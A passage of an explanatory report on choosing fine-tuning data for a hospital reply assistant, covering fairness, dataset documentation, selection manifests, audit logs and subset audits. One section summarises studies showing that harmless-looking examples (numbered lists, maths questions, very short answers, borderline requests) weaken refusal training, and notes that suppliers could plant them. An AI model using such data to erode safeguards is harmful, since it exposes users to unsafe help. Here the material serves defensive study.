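Evidence about fairness between groups is even scarcer. *SCAR* (2024), whose selector favours a consistent style, compares the fairness of models tuned on different subsets and finds that its selector does about as well as others. That comparison varies the selector, so it cannot show how a skewed validation set would affect fairness. Other papers that mention fairness mostly do so in ethics statements. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) lists the risk that selection could under-sample rarer kinds of data and reduce fairness, and *An Embarrassingly Simple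 Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) warns that selection may reweight social and linguistic biases already in the pool.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Developers usually train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, and fine-tuning can undo some of that training even when every new example is harmless. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether particular harmless examples cause most of this loss. They used keywords to remove openly harmful entries from two public instruction collections, Alpaca and Dolly. They then used ten examples of harmful requests with harmful answers to select the 100 harmless examples that most resembled them. They measured resemblance in two ways, by comparing the model's internal representations of each text and by comparing gradients with a simplified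 form of LESS.

After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set of 100, they gave it 520 harmful requests. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only those rated 5, which gave explicit help. The results for Alpaca, averaged over five runs, were:

| 100 training examples | Harmful requests that the model complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0 |
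| Lowest-ranked by gradients | 3.8 |
| Random | 13.0 |
| Random lists | 39.4 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 |
| Random mathematics questions | 56.3 |
| Openly harmful examples from another dataset | 65.8 |
| Highest-ranked by gradients | 66.5 |
| Highest-ranked by representations | 71.0 |

The selected examples did slightly more damage than openly harmful ones. Lists and mathematics questions were heavily over-represented among them. When ten examples about illegal activities guided the selection, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca records were requests for lists. When ten examples of hate speech guided it, 32 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions.

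The result for rewritten answers is the most worrying for anyone who plans to review data by reading it. When the researchers changed only the format of the answers in 100 random examples, for instance by putting "1." at the start, harmful compliance rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent. They conjecture that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that learns to begin with "1." becomes less likely to begin with an apology. Numbered steps are a sensible way to explain how to change a dressing, but if most of the hospital's 60 model replies used them, the selector might gather thousands of records in that format.

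Fine-tuning for a harmless task can also lead to unsafe behaviour. Fine-tuning on 100 random questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, resulted in 41.0 per cent harmful compliance. When He and colleagues ranked the GSM8K questions by gradients, harmful compliance was 53.4 per cent after fine-tuning on the top 100 and 19.4 per cent after fine-tuning on the bottom 100. Accuracy on the mathematics test was similar, at 21.0 and 19.2 per cent respectively, so a developer who looked only at mathematics scores would hardly notice the difference in safety.

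Later work found damaging subsets without using harmful examples to guide the search. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, looked for outliers, meaning examples with an unusually large effect on the model. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers from Alpaca raised its average harmfulness to 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 for 100 random examples. For Dolly, the scores were 3.71 and 1.21. The effect peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then declined with more, so these numbers may overstate the danger for a subset of 10,000. Mixing in as few as five examples of safe behaviour reduced the harm.

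Their first scoring method was biased by length, and over 90 per cent of the examples it picked had exceptionally short answers. Random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also made the model much more harmful, though less useful, on the one category of request they tested. Targeted selectors can also be biased towards short replies, so they might select this kind of data by accident.

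Similarity among the selected examples may also weaken a model's safety. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and drew 100 examples at random from a cluster of list questions. Training on these examples did 15.7 per cent more damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety than training on the set that He and colleagues had selected, and a similar cluster from Dolly did 16.3 per cent more. The researchers suspect that a model overfits when its training examples are too alike. Targeted selectors choose examples that have something in common, but the researchers did not test whether an ordinary targeted selector chooses examples similar enough to cause this effect.

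Another experiment tested whether a model's safety training holds up better when the safety data differs from the later fine-tuning data. It compared models built with 5,000 safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to Alpaca, then fine-tuned on Alpaca. Harmfulness reached 44.67 per cent with similar safety data and 39.67 per cent with dissimilar data. With 1,000 safety examples, the figures were 48.33 and 45.33 per cent, but random safety data gave 56.33 per cent, so similarity cannot fully explain the results.

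Newer models seem less vulnerable to the original examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested the top 100 Alpaca examples from He and colleagues' work. On another five-point scale of harmfulness, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.59 after training on them, against 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. For Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, the scores were 1.04 and 1.00. But He and colleagues chose the examples for Llama 2, so a selector using a newer model's own gradients might find examples that do more harm.

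Wang and colleagues produced a larger effect with harmless requests that the model was inclined to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 2.82, although a safety classifier flagged none of the training examples. They argue that the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and carries this habit over to requests that it should refuse. The effect was strong only when the model could not learn a narrow exception for the new examples. A hospital's records might include many harmless requests that a model would refuse, because questions about overdoses and dangerous drug combinations can sound alarming and still deserve an answer. However, the researchers used a program to generate requests that would provoke refusals, so real patients' questions may have a weaker effect.

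The problem also affects models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three such models, fine-tuned on four harmless datasets. Fine-tuning on recordings that lay close to harmful ones raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12 per cent.

Content filters offer little protection here because harmless examples can evade them entirely, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. A supplier could also plant such examples deliberately. Researchers have established that ordinary collections contain damaging subsets and that a program can find them. Most of the selectors in these experiments were designed to find damaging examples. The claim that an ordinary selector would often pick the same examples when searching for good medical replies is an inference, supported mainly by the results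 for lists and mathematics.

### From the validation set to the model, link by link

A biased validation set produces a biased model only if it changes which records the selector keeps and those records change how the model behaves.

There is good evidence that steering examples affect what a selector keeps. When He and colleagues replaced ten examples about illegal activities with ten about hate speech, the most noticeable pattern in the selected data changed from lists to mathematics. The effect varies in strength, however, and changing the target hardly altered the rankings in Lee and colleagues' mathematics pools.

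The link from records to behaviour is also well established for task performance, refusals and answer length. He and colleagues' rewritten lists are especially strong evidence because the researchers changed the format but kept the underlying examples the same. The evidence for social bias is weaker. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, which was built on a model trained on C4, with questions that made it choose between people of different ethnicities. It associated Jewish people with positive descriptions more often than it did Arab people. In C4 itself, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The researchers say they have not shown that the difference in C4 caused the difference in the model's answers.

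Counting the examples from each group in the training data is not enough to predict how well a model will serve those groups. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tests this on five datasets using classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and measures accuracy for the group each classifier handles worst. When the selector kept 40 per cent of the data, choosing difficult examples reduced bias in the subset and generally gave the best accuracy for the worst-off group. In much smaller subsets, choosing difficult examples still gave the least biased data, but accuracy for that group was unexpectedly low. The hospital keeps 5 per cent of its pool, so it should not assume that a balanced subset will produce an assistant that serves all groups equally well.

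The study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole chain, since it started with ten plainly harmful steering examples and ended with a harmful model. But their simplest gradient method failed. When they selected Dolly records only for similarity to the harmful examples, the top 100 led to 4.9 per cent harmful compliance, compared with 8.2 per cent for random records and 47.9 per cent for the bottom 100. To get a sensible ranking, they had to add a set of safe answers and favour records that were close to the harmful examples and far from the safe ones. A harmful steering set can therefore produce a harmful model, but a selector may also fail to pass on what is in the set, or even reverse it.

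No published experiment appears to have varied only the social make-up of a target validation set and then measured how the fine-tuned model treats different groups. The claim that an unrepresentative validation set makes a model unfair is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one.

Researchers could base such an experiment on the hospital's data by writing five versions of the 60 messages, each with the same medical questions and the same correct advice. The share of messages written in second-language English would be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% across the five versions. Researchers would keep the pool, selector, budget and training settings fixed, and run each version with four different warm-up samples, because changing the warm-up sample alone can replace much of the selected subset. This would produce 20 fine-tuned models, plus four trained on random records for comparison.

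The computation would be manageable with LESS, because the same stored gradients can be used for all five versions of the validation set. At the speed Xia and colleagues reported, four warm-ups would take roughly 200 hours on one graphics processor, not including the time to train the models.

The researchers would then test each model on matched pairs of new messages that ask the same question in fluent and second-language English. People who did not know which model wrote a reply would judge whether it was correct, clear and polite. If each group had separate messages, the test would need about 1,100 messages per group for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptable replies from 80 to 75 per cent. Matched pairs would probably need fewer.

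A further set of models would show whether the bias comes from each group's share of the subset or from the particular records selected. The researchers would take the subset selected using the most skewed validation set and restore each group's share to its level in the pool, using the highest-scoring records from each group. If the gap in reply quality disappeared, counting groups before training would be a useful safeguard. If the gap remained, the bias would lie in which records the selector had kept from each group, and a subset could match the pool's group shares and still produce an unfair assistant.

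## Writing the records for the validation set and the selection run

If the hospital's assistant starts giving curt replies a year after launch, whoever investigates will need to know which 60 messages steered the selection, who wrote the model replies, and what the selector did with them. Researchers have designed several forms for documenting datasets, and the hospital can borrow most of its questions from them. It will have to add a few of its own, because none of those forms was designed for a file used to choose other data.

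### Forms that already exist

The best-known form is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish the operating characteristics and test results of every component. Their datasheet has about fifty questions in seven groups, covering why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and how its owners distribute and maintain it. If the data concerns people, the creators also state whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it and can withdraw consent.

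The datasheet question closest to a dataset's role in selecting other data covers the recommended training, validation and test splits and the reasons for them. The hospital could truthfully answer "validation" and leave readers thinking that it had used the 60 messages only to evaluate the model. The hospital also needs to track provenance and versions and to prove what a dataset contains, but Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets for either purpose.

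Gebru and colleagues first put their legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but spread them through the other sections after tests in which product teams tended to avoid answering them. The hospital could likewise ask about consent in the same place as it asks where each message came from.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 specifically for language data. These describe the people behind a text, including those who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues repeat the suggestion that a labeller's native language or socioeconomic status may be worth recording. This suits a validation set, because a few staff members set the standard for every reply. Data cards are shorter. Google released one as a lightweight datasheet, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, has a version called a dataset card. A careful author could explain in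 any of these documents that a file guides the selection of fine-tuning data, but would have to do so unprompted.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The MLCommons consortium published version 1.1 in January (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). A Croissant file lists the dataset's name, licence, creators, version and files, and describes the fields in each record. For provenance, it can use PROV-O, a standard vocabulary that links data to the activities that produced it and the people or programs responsible. These links can apply to single values, so the hospital could record an author for each of its 60 replies. A Croissant file can also include terms of use that software can check, such as a rule that limits health data to non-commercial research. When it announced the new version, MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets had Croissant descriptions.

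Croissant's standard labels for splits are training, validation and test, so a validation file used to select data gets the same label as one used only to evaluate the model. The hospital can record the difference with PROV-O by describing the selected subset as derived from the candidate pool through an activity that used the validation set. However, MLCommons leaves the interpretation of outside vocabularies to whoever reads the Croissant file, so the hospital and its auditors would have to agree on what that description means.

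Licences need separate attention because the licence shown on a website may be wrong. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. It found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing more than 70 per cent of the time and wrong more than 50 per cent of the time. The audit covered the datasets' terms of use, not whether they had been used to choose other datasets.

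### How much of the form gets filled in

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets for the information that a good datasheet would contain. Very few had more than half of it. Almost all the pages described tasks people had already used the data for, but only two listed unsuitable uses, and none explained what happened to older versions. Two of the 38 datasets about people had information on consent. The study first appeared in 2023 and the repositories have grown a lot since, so the exact figures may have changed.

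The layout of the website made a large difference. Recommended splits appeared for 92 per cent of the datasets on Hugging Face, but for only 8 to 12 per cent on the three other sites. Links to papers that used the data appeared for every dataset on one site and for none on two others. Rondina and colleagues attribute these differences to whether a site's form has a place for the information. If so, adding a box labelled "steers the selection of other data" to the form could improve the records more than advising people to be thorough.

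Popular datasets also tend to have more complete documentation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 per cent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. A hospital's private file of 60 messages has no outside users to question it, so its owners may feel as little pressure to document it as the owners of a dataset nobody downloads.

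Records tend to be weakest on where the data came from. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards and found that only 18 per cent gave the source of the data. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard for medical imaging data, gave four established datasets an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance, though the scale was its own. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that datasets with crowdsourced labels tended to have less complete cards, perhaps because nobody oversaw the whole process.

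Research papers do better. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers about datasets and found an average of 19.2 per paper. More than 90 per cent of the papers discussed the data's limitations, but fewer than 25 per cent gave the period of collection. A language model labelled 500 of the papers and nobody checked the labels, so the averages are approximate. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires Croissant's responsible-AI fields for dataset submissions, which should improve the files that researchers publish there but will not affect files that companies keep private.

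Developers who take their validation examples from published tests may inherit very little documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found a median completeness of 10.7 per cent in the records of 635 benchmarks. The records usually included scores but often lacked a description of the benchmark. Model documentation will not fill the gap either. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found that most machine-readable parts lists for models omitted the datasets behind the models.

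### The record for the validation set

The first field, purpose, should state a narrow use, which is to guide the selection of training data for the reply assistant. It should also list unapproved uses, such as choosing a learning rate or testing the finished model.

The authors field should list the people who wrote the messages separately from those who wrote the replies, with the number each person wrote. The selector keeps about 167 records for every message in the file. If one nurse wrote 31 of the 60 replies, that nurse's writing makes up about half of the standard used to select the whole subset. In a collection of 300,000 examples by hundreds of writers, one person's habits would mostly average out.

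The sampling frame is the list or source from which the examples came, such as all messages sent through the hospital's website between October and December. People who telephone or write letters are missing from that frame, however fairly the staff sample from it. Even a fair sample can miss people when it is this small. If a group makes up a share *p* of the frame, the chance that a random sample of *M* messages contains nobody from the group is approximately

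$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^M$$

A group that sends 5 per cent of messages has about a 5 per cent chance of being missing from a random sample of 60 messages, and a 63 per cent chance with a sample of nine. A group that sends 1 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of being missing even from a sample of 60. The hospital may therefore do better to choose some messages deliberately, as long as the record shows which ones and why.

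Consent and licence also need more care for the validation set than for the pool. A patient may have agreed to let the hospital use a message for training without realising that it would be used as an example for choosing thousands of others. Withdrawal is harder too, because a message in the validation set has already affected the score of every record, and removing its influence means running the selection again. If a patient withdraws a record from the pool before training, the hospital can delete it and take the next record on the list. The licence field should name the document that grants permission and the person who read it, rather than contain a label copied from a website.

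Coverage means counts of the people, languages and subjects in the file. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) organises this work around who is in the data, what is in it, and how the two go together. The last is easy to forget, but a file might include five messages in second-language English and twenty about medication, yet none about medication in second-language English. The paper also distinguishes between facts read directly from the data and facts inferred by a program. With 60 messages, staff can check most facts themselves and avoid the errors of dialect classifiers, though they should record a patient's language or age only if they know it. The hospital should also count the replies by length and format, because short answers and numbered lists can both affect what a selector keeps.

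Known gaps belong in a separate field, because a table of counts shows only the categories somebody thought to count. The hospital might know that it has no messages from parents writing about a child, or from people who use an interpreter. A validation set that represents Bengali with a single question has so many gaps that a full list would be longer than the file.

The validation and test sets might overlap because the same message appears in both, the same patient wrote a similar message in each, or one doctor wrote the model replies for both. With 60 validation messages and 600 test messages, there are 36,000 pairs. A program can rank these by similarity, and a person can read the closest few hundred. A few shared messages matter more here than in a large validation set, because each one is used both to choose the training data and to evaluate the model trained on it. The field should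 also record whether both files came from the same source, because they may then have the same gaps.

The last fields record the approver, the date of approval, the version and use approved, and the change history. The history should give the wording of each change and the reason for it, since rewriting even six replies changes a tenth of the target.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) recommends adding a few security questions to datasheets. The most important one to answer for this file is who could read it before the suppliers delivered their records, because a supplier that had seen the 60 messages could write records to match them.

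### The selection manifest

The selection manifest describes what a program did, so the program can write most of it, unlike the validation-set record, which describes a file that people wrote. The first half of the manifest identifies everything that determined the subset, from the pool to the random seeds, and the second half contains the results.

Names such as "final_pool_v2" are poor identifiers because someone can change the file and keep the name. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, is more reliable. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash in the manifest matches the hash of the file on the hospital's disk, that file is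 the one recorded in the manifest.

A hash can't show that the contents are true or that the hospital had permission to use them. It also depends on the exact bytes, so opening and resaving a spreadsheet may change the hash even if every word stays the same. People can also fill in the field incorrectly. The opening example in MLCommons' specification has values of only 32 characters in its SHA-256 fields. A program should therefore compute and check each hash, so that nobody has to copy it by hand.

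The manifest needs one hash for the whole pool, to detect any change, and one for each record, to identify which records changed. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 200,000 records take up 6.4 megabytes.

The manifest should contain the exact version of the selector's code, every setting, the text template and the versions of the supporting software. It should list the warm-up records themselves, because changing them can replace much of the subset. A random seed alone is not enough, since the same seed can draw different records if someone has sorted the pool differently or updated the software. The manifest should also include hashes of the reference checkpoints, and the hospital should keep the checkpoint files. With LESS, those files must include the running averages that Adam holds for each parameter, because nobody can recompute the scores without them.

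The results begin with a score for every record in the pool, including the 190,000 that the selector rejected. Without the rejected records, an auditor could count the second-language writers in the subset but could not work out their enrichment factor. If the 10,000th and 10,001st records, on either side of the cut-off, have almost the same score, the choice between them was close to arbitrary, and a rerun might reverse it. Because graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, even an exact repeat may swap a few records near the cut-off, so an auditor needs the saved scores to see what happened in the original run.

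Saving the score of each training record against each validation message is also useful. For the hospital, this would be 12 million numbers, or 48 megabytes at four bytes each. An investigator could then start from one curt reply in the validation set and list the training records that scored highest against it.

Every run should have a manifest, including those the team abandoned. A team might run the selector six times with different warm-up samples, train six models and keep the best. If only the winning run had a manifest, readers would think the team had run the selector once, rather than chosen the best of six results.

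### Connecting the records to decisions

A run can have a perfect manifest even if nobody authorised it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that holds technical events and human decisions in one sequence. The log records three kinds of decision. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal rules, within stated limits. An attestation is a statement that someone takes responsibility for, such as that the licences are in order. Each entry names its owner and lists the reasons, the items it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents.

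Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the fifth entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the sixth. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that keeps such a log and checks that the hashes match. It can register datasets, record training runs and let staff enter decisions. They don't describe an event for data selection, but the library accepts new event types, so the hospital could add one that contains the manifest's hash.

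The hospital's sequence might run as follows:

1. A program registers version 1.2 of the validation set, with its hash.
2. The deputy medical director approves that version for selection only.
3. The selector checks that the file's hash matches the approved one, runs, and logs the hash of its manifest.
4. The head of data grants a waiver for records whose origin is unknown.
5. Someone who did not run the selector approves the subset after an audit.
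6. Training starts, and its log entry includes the hash of the subset.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors could require approval before any deployment. The hospital can apply the same idea earlier by having the software block any selection run that has not been approved.

Someone who controls the whole log can edit the fifth entry, recompute every hash after it, and still pass the check. The hospital can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which Ojewale and colleagues also mention. This protects entries from later changes but does not ensure they were true when written, and proving to an outsider that a record is true takes other methods. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another.

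### When nobody knows where a record came from

The hospital can interview the people who wrote its 60 messages, but it can't do that for most of the pool. A supplier may have bought its records from a company that merged three public collections, each of which had copied from older ones. Flan V2, which supplied part of the pool in the LESS experiments, is a compilation of many earlier datasets. At each step somebody may drop a column, translate the text, remove duplicates or replace several licences with one. A link to the previous dataset is accurate but traces the data back only one step.

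Synthetic records raise a different problem, because their immediate author is a program. MLCommons gives an example of a Croissant file that lists version 1.2 of a data generator as the source of a set of labels. That helps, but a reader would also want the generator's instructions, any examples it copied from and its training data. Stanford researchers made the Alpaca collection by giving an OpenAI model 175 tasks written by people and having it generate about 52,000 more. Anyone documenting an Alpaca record should look at those 175 tasks for the same reason an auditor should look at the hospital's 60 messages.

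The provenance record therefore needs a way to show that an origin is unknown. For each data record, the hospital could mark the origin as documented, stated by the supplier, or unknown. "Documented" would mean that a member of staff had seen the original source or its licence. A supplier's statement would count as weaker evidence. A synthetic record's origin could be documented as far back as its generator but unknown beyond that. These labels must stay attached to the records through selection so that the hospital can see whether selection increases the share with unknown origins, for example from 9 per cent of the pool to 12 per cent of the subset.

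### Two specimen records

All the entries below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Validation-set record | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Patient replies, version 1.2; 60 examples; hash 9f3a…c41e |
| Purpose | To steer the selection of training data for the reply assistant. Not approved for tuning, testing or release decisions |
| Authors | Messages: 48 from patients, with names removed; 12 invented by a pharmacist. Replies: 31 by nurse A, 17 by nurse B, 12 by the pharmacist |
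| Sampling frame | 9,400 messages sent through the website, October to December 2025; 48 drawn at random. No telephone calls or letters |
| Consent and licence | 48 signed forms that mention use in choosing training data. The hospital owns the replies |
| Coverage by topic | Appointments 22, medication 20, test results 12, other 6 |
| Coverage by patient | Fluent English 55, second-language English 5; adults under 65 43, aged 65 or over 17 |
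| Replies | Median 70 words; 58 in prose, 2 as numbered lists |
| Known gaps | No parents writing about children; no users of interpreters; no second-language messages about medication |
| Overlap with test set | No shared messages or patients among 600. Both files come from the website; nurse A wrote replies for both |
| Approver | Dr R. Osei, deputy medical director, 14 April 2026, for selection only |
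| Changes | 1.0, 2 March: first version. 1.1, 30 March: replaced two messages after patients withdrew. 1.2, 9 April: rewrote six curt replies |

| Selection manifest | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Second of two, 20 April 2026. The first stopped when a disk failed; its manifest is on file |
| Candidate pool | Version 5; 200,000 records from eight suppliers; hash 71bc…08d2; separate list of record hashes |
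| Validation set | Version 1.2; hash 9f3a…c41e; four groups by topic |
| Selector | LESS; code version 4b7d2e1; cosine similarity; 8,192 numbers per gradient; best score across the four topics |
| Text preparation | Template 3; cut off at 2,048 tokens |
| Warm-up | 10,000 records drawn at random; list attached |
| Seeds | Warm-up draw 17, training order 18, compression table 19 |
| Reference checkpoints | Four, one after each pass, with Adam's averages; hashes attached |
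| Scores | All 200,000 records, by topic and by message; hash e602…5fa9 |
| Cut-off | 10,000th record 0.04127; 10,001st record 0.04126; no ties |
| Outcome | 10,000 selected, 190,000 rejected; both lists attached |
| Origin of selected records | Documented 6,100; stated by supplier 2,700; unknown 1,200 |
| Origin of pool records | Documented 130,000; stated by supplier 52,000; unknown 18,000 |
| Decisions | Approval of validation set: log entry 412. Waiver for records of unknown origin, pilot only, until 31 July: entry 415. Approval of subset: awaiting audit |

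The matching hashes show that the selector used the version Dr Osei approved. The two records together also show how much each message influences the selection. Because LESS scores each topic separately, each of the six messages under "other" has about a sixth of the influence on its topic's scores, while each appointment message has about a twenty-second. A bad reply to one of those six could therefore do more damage than a bad reply about appointments, and the approver should read them with that in mind.

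### Costs and objections

The objection about storage is the easiest to answer. Yang and colleagues measured the scoring data for four pools and three tasks at 35,480 megabytes for LESS, 26.0 for Train on Validation and 6.5 for TACS. LESS with four checkpoints would need about 26 gigabytes for the hospital's pool, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The larger file also lets an auditor reuse the stored gradients to test a changed validation set, whereas TACS has to be rerun from the start. TACS trains on all the validation messages together, so an auditor cannot break its scores down by message afterwards. A hospital short of storage space could delete the gradients after the audit and keep the checkpoints, since anyone with the pool and the code could use the checkpoints to recompute the gradients in a day or two of processor time.

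Privacy is a more serious problem. To document what the selector rejected, the hospital might keep 190,000 patient records that it has no other reason to hold. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content out of logs and favouring metadata over raw text. The hospital can follow this advice by storing identifiers, hashes, scores and group labels in the manifest, and leaving the text with the suppliers or deleting it after the audit. Some later questions would then become unanswerable, because if a supplier deletes a rejected record, the hospital can't recover it from the hash. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the text of a random sample of rejected records, plus those just below the cut-off, for a fixed period and under strict access rules.

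Hashes also need protection. If a record held only a date of birth and a yes-or-no answer, someone could hash all of the roughly 73,000 combinations for the past century and quickly find the match. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the hospital stores those values separately.

Trade secrets can also conflict with openness. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet may expose its owner to legal risk or accidentally release proprietary information. The hospital has to keep each supplier's collection confidential from the other suppliers, and its validation set confidential from all of them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations exchange signed references to log entries, together with hashes and a short summary. A supplier could then confirm which version of its collection the hospital used without seeing any other supplier's collection.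 The supplier would still have to trust the summary, or an auditor who has seen the full record.

The strongest objection to these records is that nobody will read them. Díaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners struggled to see why they needed documentation or what to put in it. Gebru and colleagues expect teams to write datasheets only if doing so fits into their existing work. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future studies the questions of how auditors use such logs and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour. Writing these records will certainly take time, and so far the case for their benefits rests mostly on argument.

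Automation can reduce that time, but it suits some fields of a record much better than others. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that writes Croissant descriptions for biomedical data that its holders are not allowed to upload. The tool can work out the structure of the files, but someone has to supply the responsible-AI information. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that extract metadata from papers, and even the best were far from reliable on long answers that require judgement. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make people think while they can still change the data.

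The hospital can act on both points. Its software should write the manifest, because people make mistakes when they copy settings and hashes, and should not run if the validation set's hash doesn't match an approved version. Staff should write the validation-set record by hand. The approver should then read all 60 messages and replies, which would take about two hours at two minutes each. Reading the 200,000 records in the pool at the same speed would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

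## Auditing the selected subset by counting and sampling

The hospital's selector has kept 10,000 records, and someone who did not run the selector must approve them before anyone trains on them. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work. An auditor with the manifest and the provenance records can do the counts in an afternoon and then decide what to read.

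### Selection rates by group

Suppose the selector kept 300 of the pool's 24,000 Spanish messages and 9,700 of the other 176,000 records. The selection rates are 1.25 and 5.5 per cent, so a Spanish record was less than a quarter as likely to be kept as any other record. A selector that ignored language would have kept about 1,200 Spanish records, with a standard deviation of 32, so chance cannot explain the shortfall of 900.

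The validation set is a likely cause, because all 60 of its messages are in English, but adding Spanish messages might not be enough. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, trained small language models on web text in six languages, about half of it Chinese, and steered the selection with test questions balanced across the six. Their own selector, which learns from the model's gradients, took about 80 per cent of its text from Chinese, and the model got worse at the other five languages. A simpler selector, which compares the meaning of texts, took 17.6 per cent from Chinese with the same test questions, and 0.1 per cent when high-quality web pages replaced the questions. These were pretraining runs, so the effects may differ in size for fine-tuning. Still, a balanced validation set does not guarantee a balanced subset, so the auditor has to count what the selector kept.

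Whether the gap is a fault depends on what the assistant is for. If the hospital has a separate service for Spanish speakers and will never use this assistant for them, dropping most of the Spanish records was correct. If 12 per cent of the messages the assistant will answer are in Spanish, a subset that is 3 per cent Spanish is a problem. Spanish speakers' share of future users matters more here than the share of Spanish records in the pool, which only reflects what the suppliers had available.

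A gap between groups can also come from a difference in what the groups write about. The totals above would be the same if most of the Spanish records were about billing, which the validation set does not cover:

| Topic | Spanish records kept | Rate (%) | Other records kept | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 100 of 20,000 | 0.5 | 80 of 16,000 | 0.5 |
| Medical | 200 of 4,000 | 5.0 | 9,620 of 160,000 | 6.0 |
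| All | 300 of 24,000 | 1.25 | 9,700 of 176,000 | 5.5 |

In this case the selector treated the two languages almost alike within each topic, so the hospital should look for more medical records in Spanish, because changing the selector would achieve little. Knowing this does not help Spanish-speaking patients, though, because the model would still learn from only 300 Spanish examples. Hong and colleagues do not conclude that their image filter rejects images because of the group they show, since some groups' images may come from websites with better captions, but they similarly argue that the disparity matters anyway.

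Counting one category at a time can also hide gaps. In Hong and colleagues' data, images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1 per cent before filtering and by 63.9 per cent afterwards, but among the youngest faces the filter favoured girls. An auditor should therefore count combinations such as language and topic or age and sex, although rates from small cells are unreliable.

Díaz and colleagues list possible responses to a finding like this: adding data, removing data, tagging it, flagging the problem for later tests, or not using the dataset. The hospital could take the top 5 per cent within each language, which would add 900 Spanish records and remove 900 others. The selector gave those extra records lower scores, so training on them may work less well. The hospital could instead add Spanish messages to the validation set, which would require a new version, a new approval and another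 run. If it does neither, it should state in the documentation that staff must not use the assistant for Spanish messages.

### Groups that nobody recorded

A program can recognise Spanish fairly reliably, but few suppliers record a writer's age, dialect or first language. If the auditor infers these traits from the text, errors in the inferred labels can hide a real gap.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the selector kept 200 of the pool's 8,000 second-language records, an enrichment factor of 0.5. The auditor's program identifies 80 per cent of the 8,000, but also wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other 192,000 records as second-language. It therefore puts 16,000 records in the group, 9,600 of them wrongly. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the selector's choices, about 650 of the 16,000 will be in the subset. The auditor would calculate an enrichment factor of 0.81 instead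 of 0.5 and might well accept it.

Keyword searches can also miscount social groups. Hong and colleagues searched for words that name social groups, then dropped "white" and "black" because those words mostly described clothing. Díaz and colleagues warn that such measures need adapting to each place because the words people use for social groups vary. The best safeguard is to check a few hundred labels by hand, drawn from inside and outside the inferred group and from both selected and rejected records. The audit report should give the error rates beside the selection rates.

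### Testing the suppliers

The next count is by supplier. If supplier *s* provided *n* of the *N* records in the pool, and the selector kept *X* of them among its *k* choices, its enrichment factor is

$$E_s = \frac{X/k}{n/N}$$

A supplier that contributed 4,000 records accounts for 2 per cent of the hospital's pool. If 320 of those records are in the subset, the supplier accounts for 3.2 per cent of the subset, and its enrichment factor is 3.2 / 2 = 1.6.

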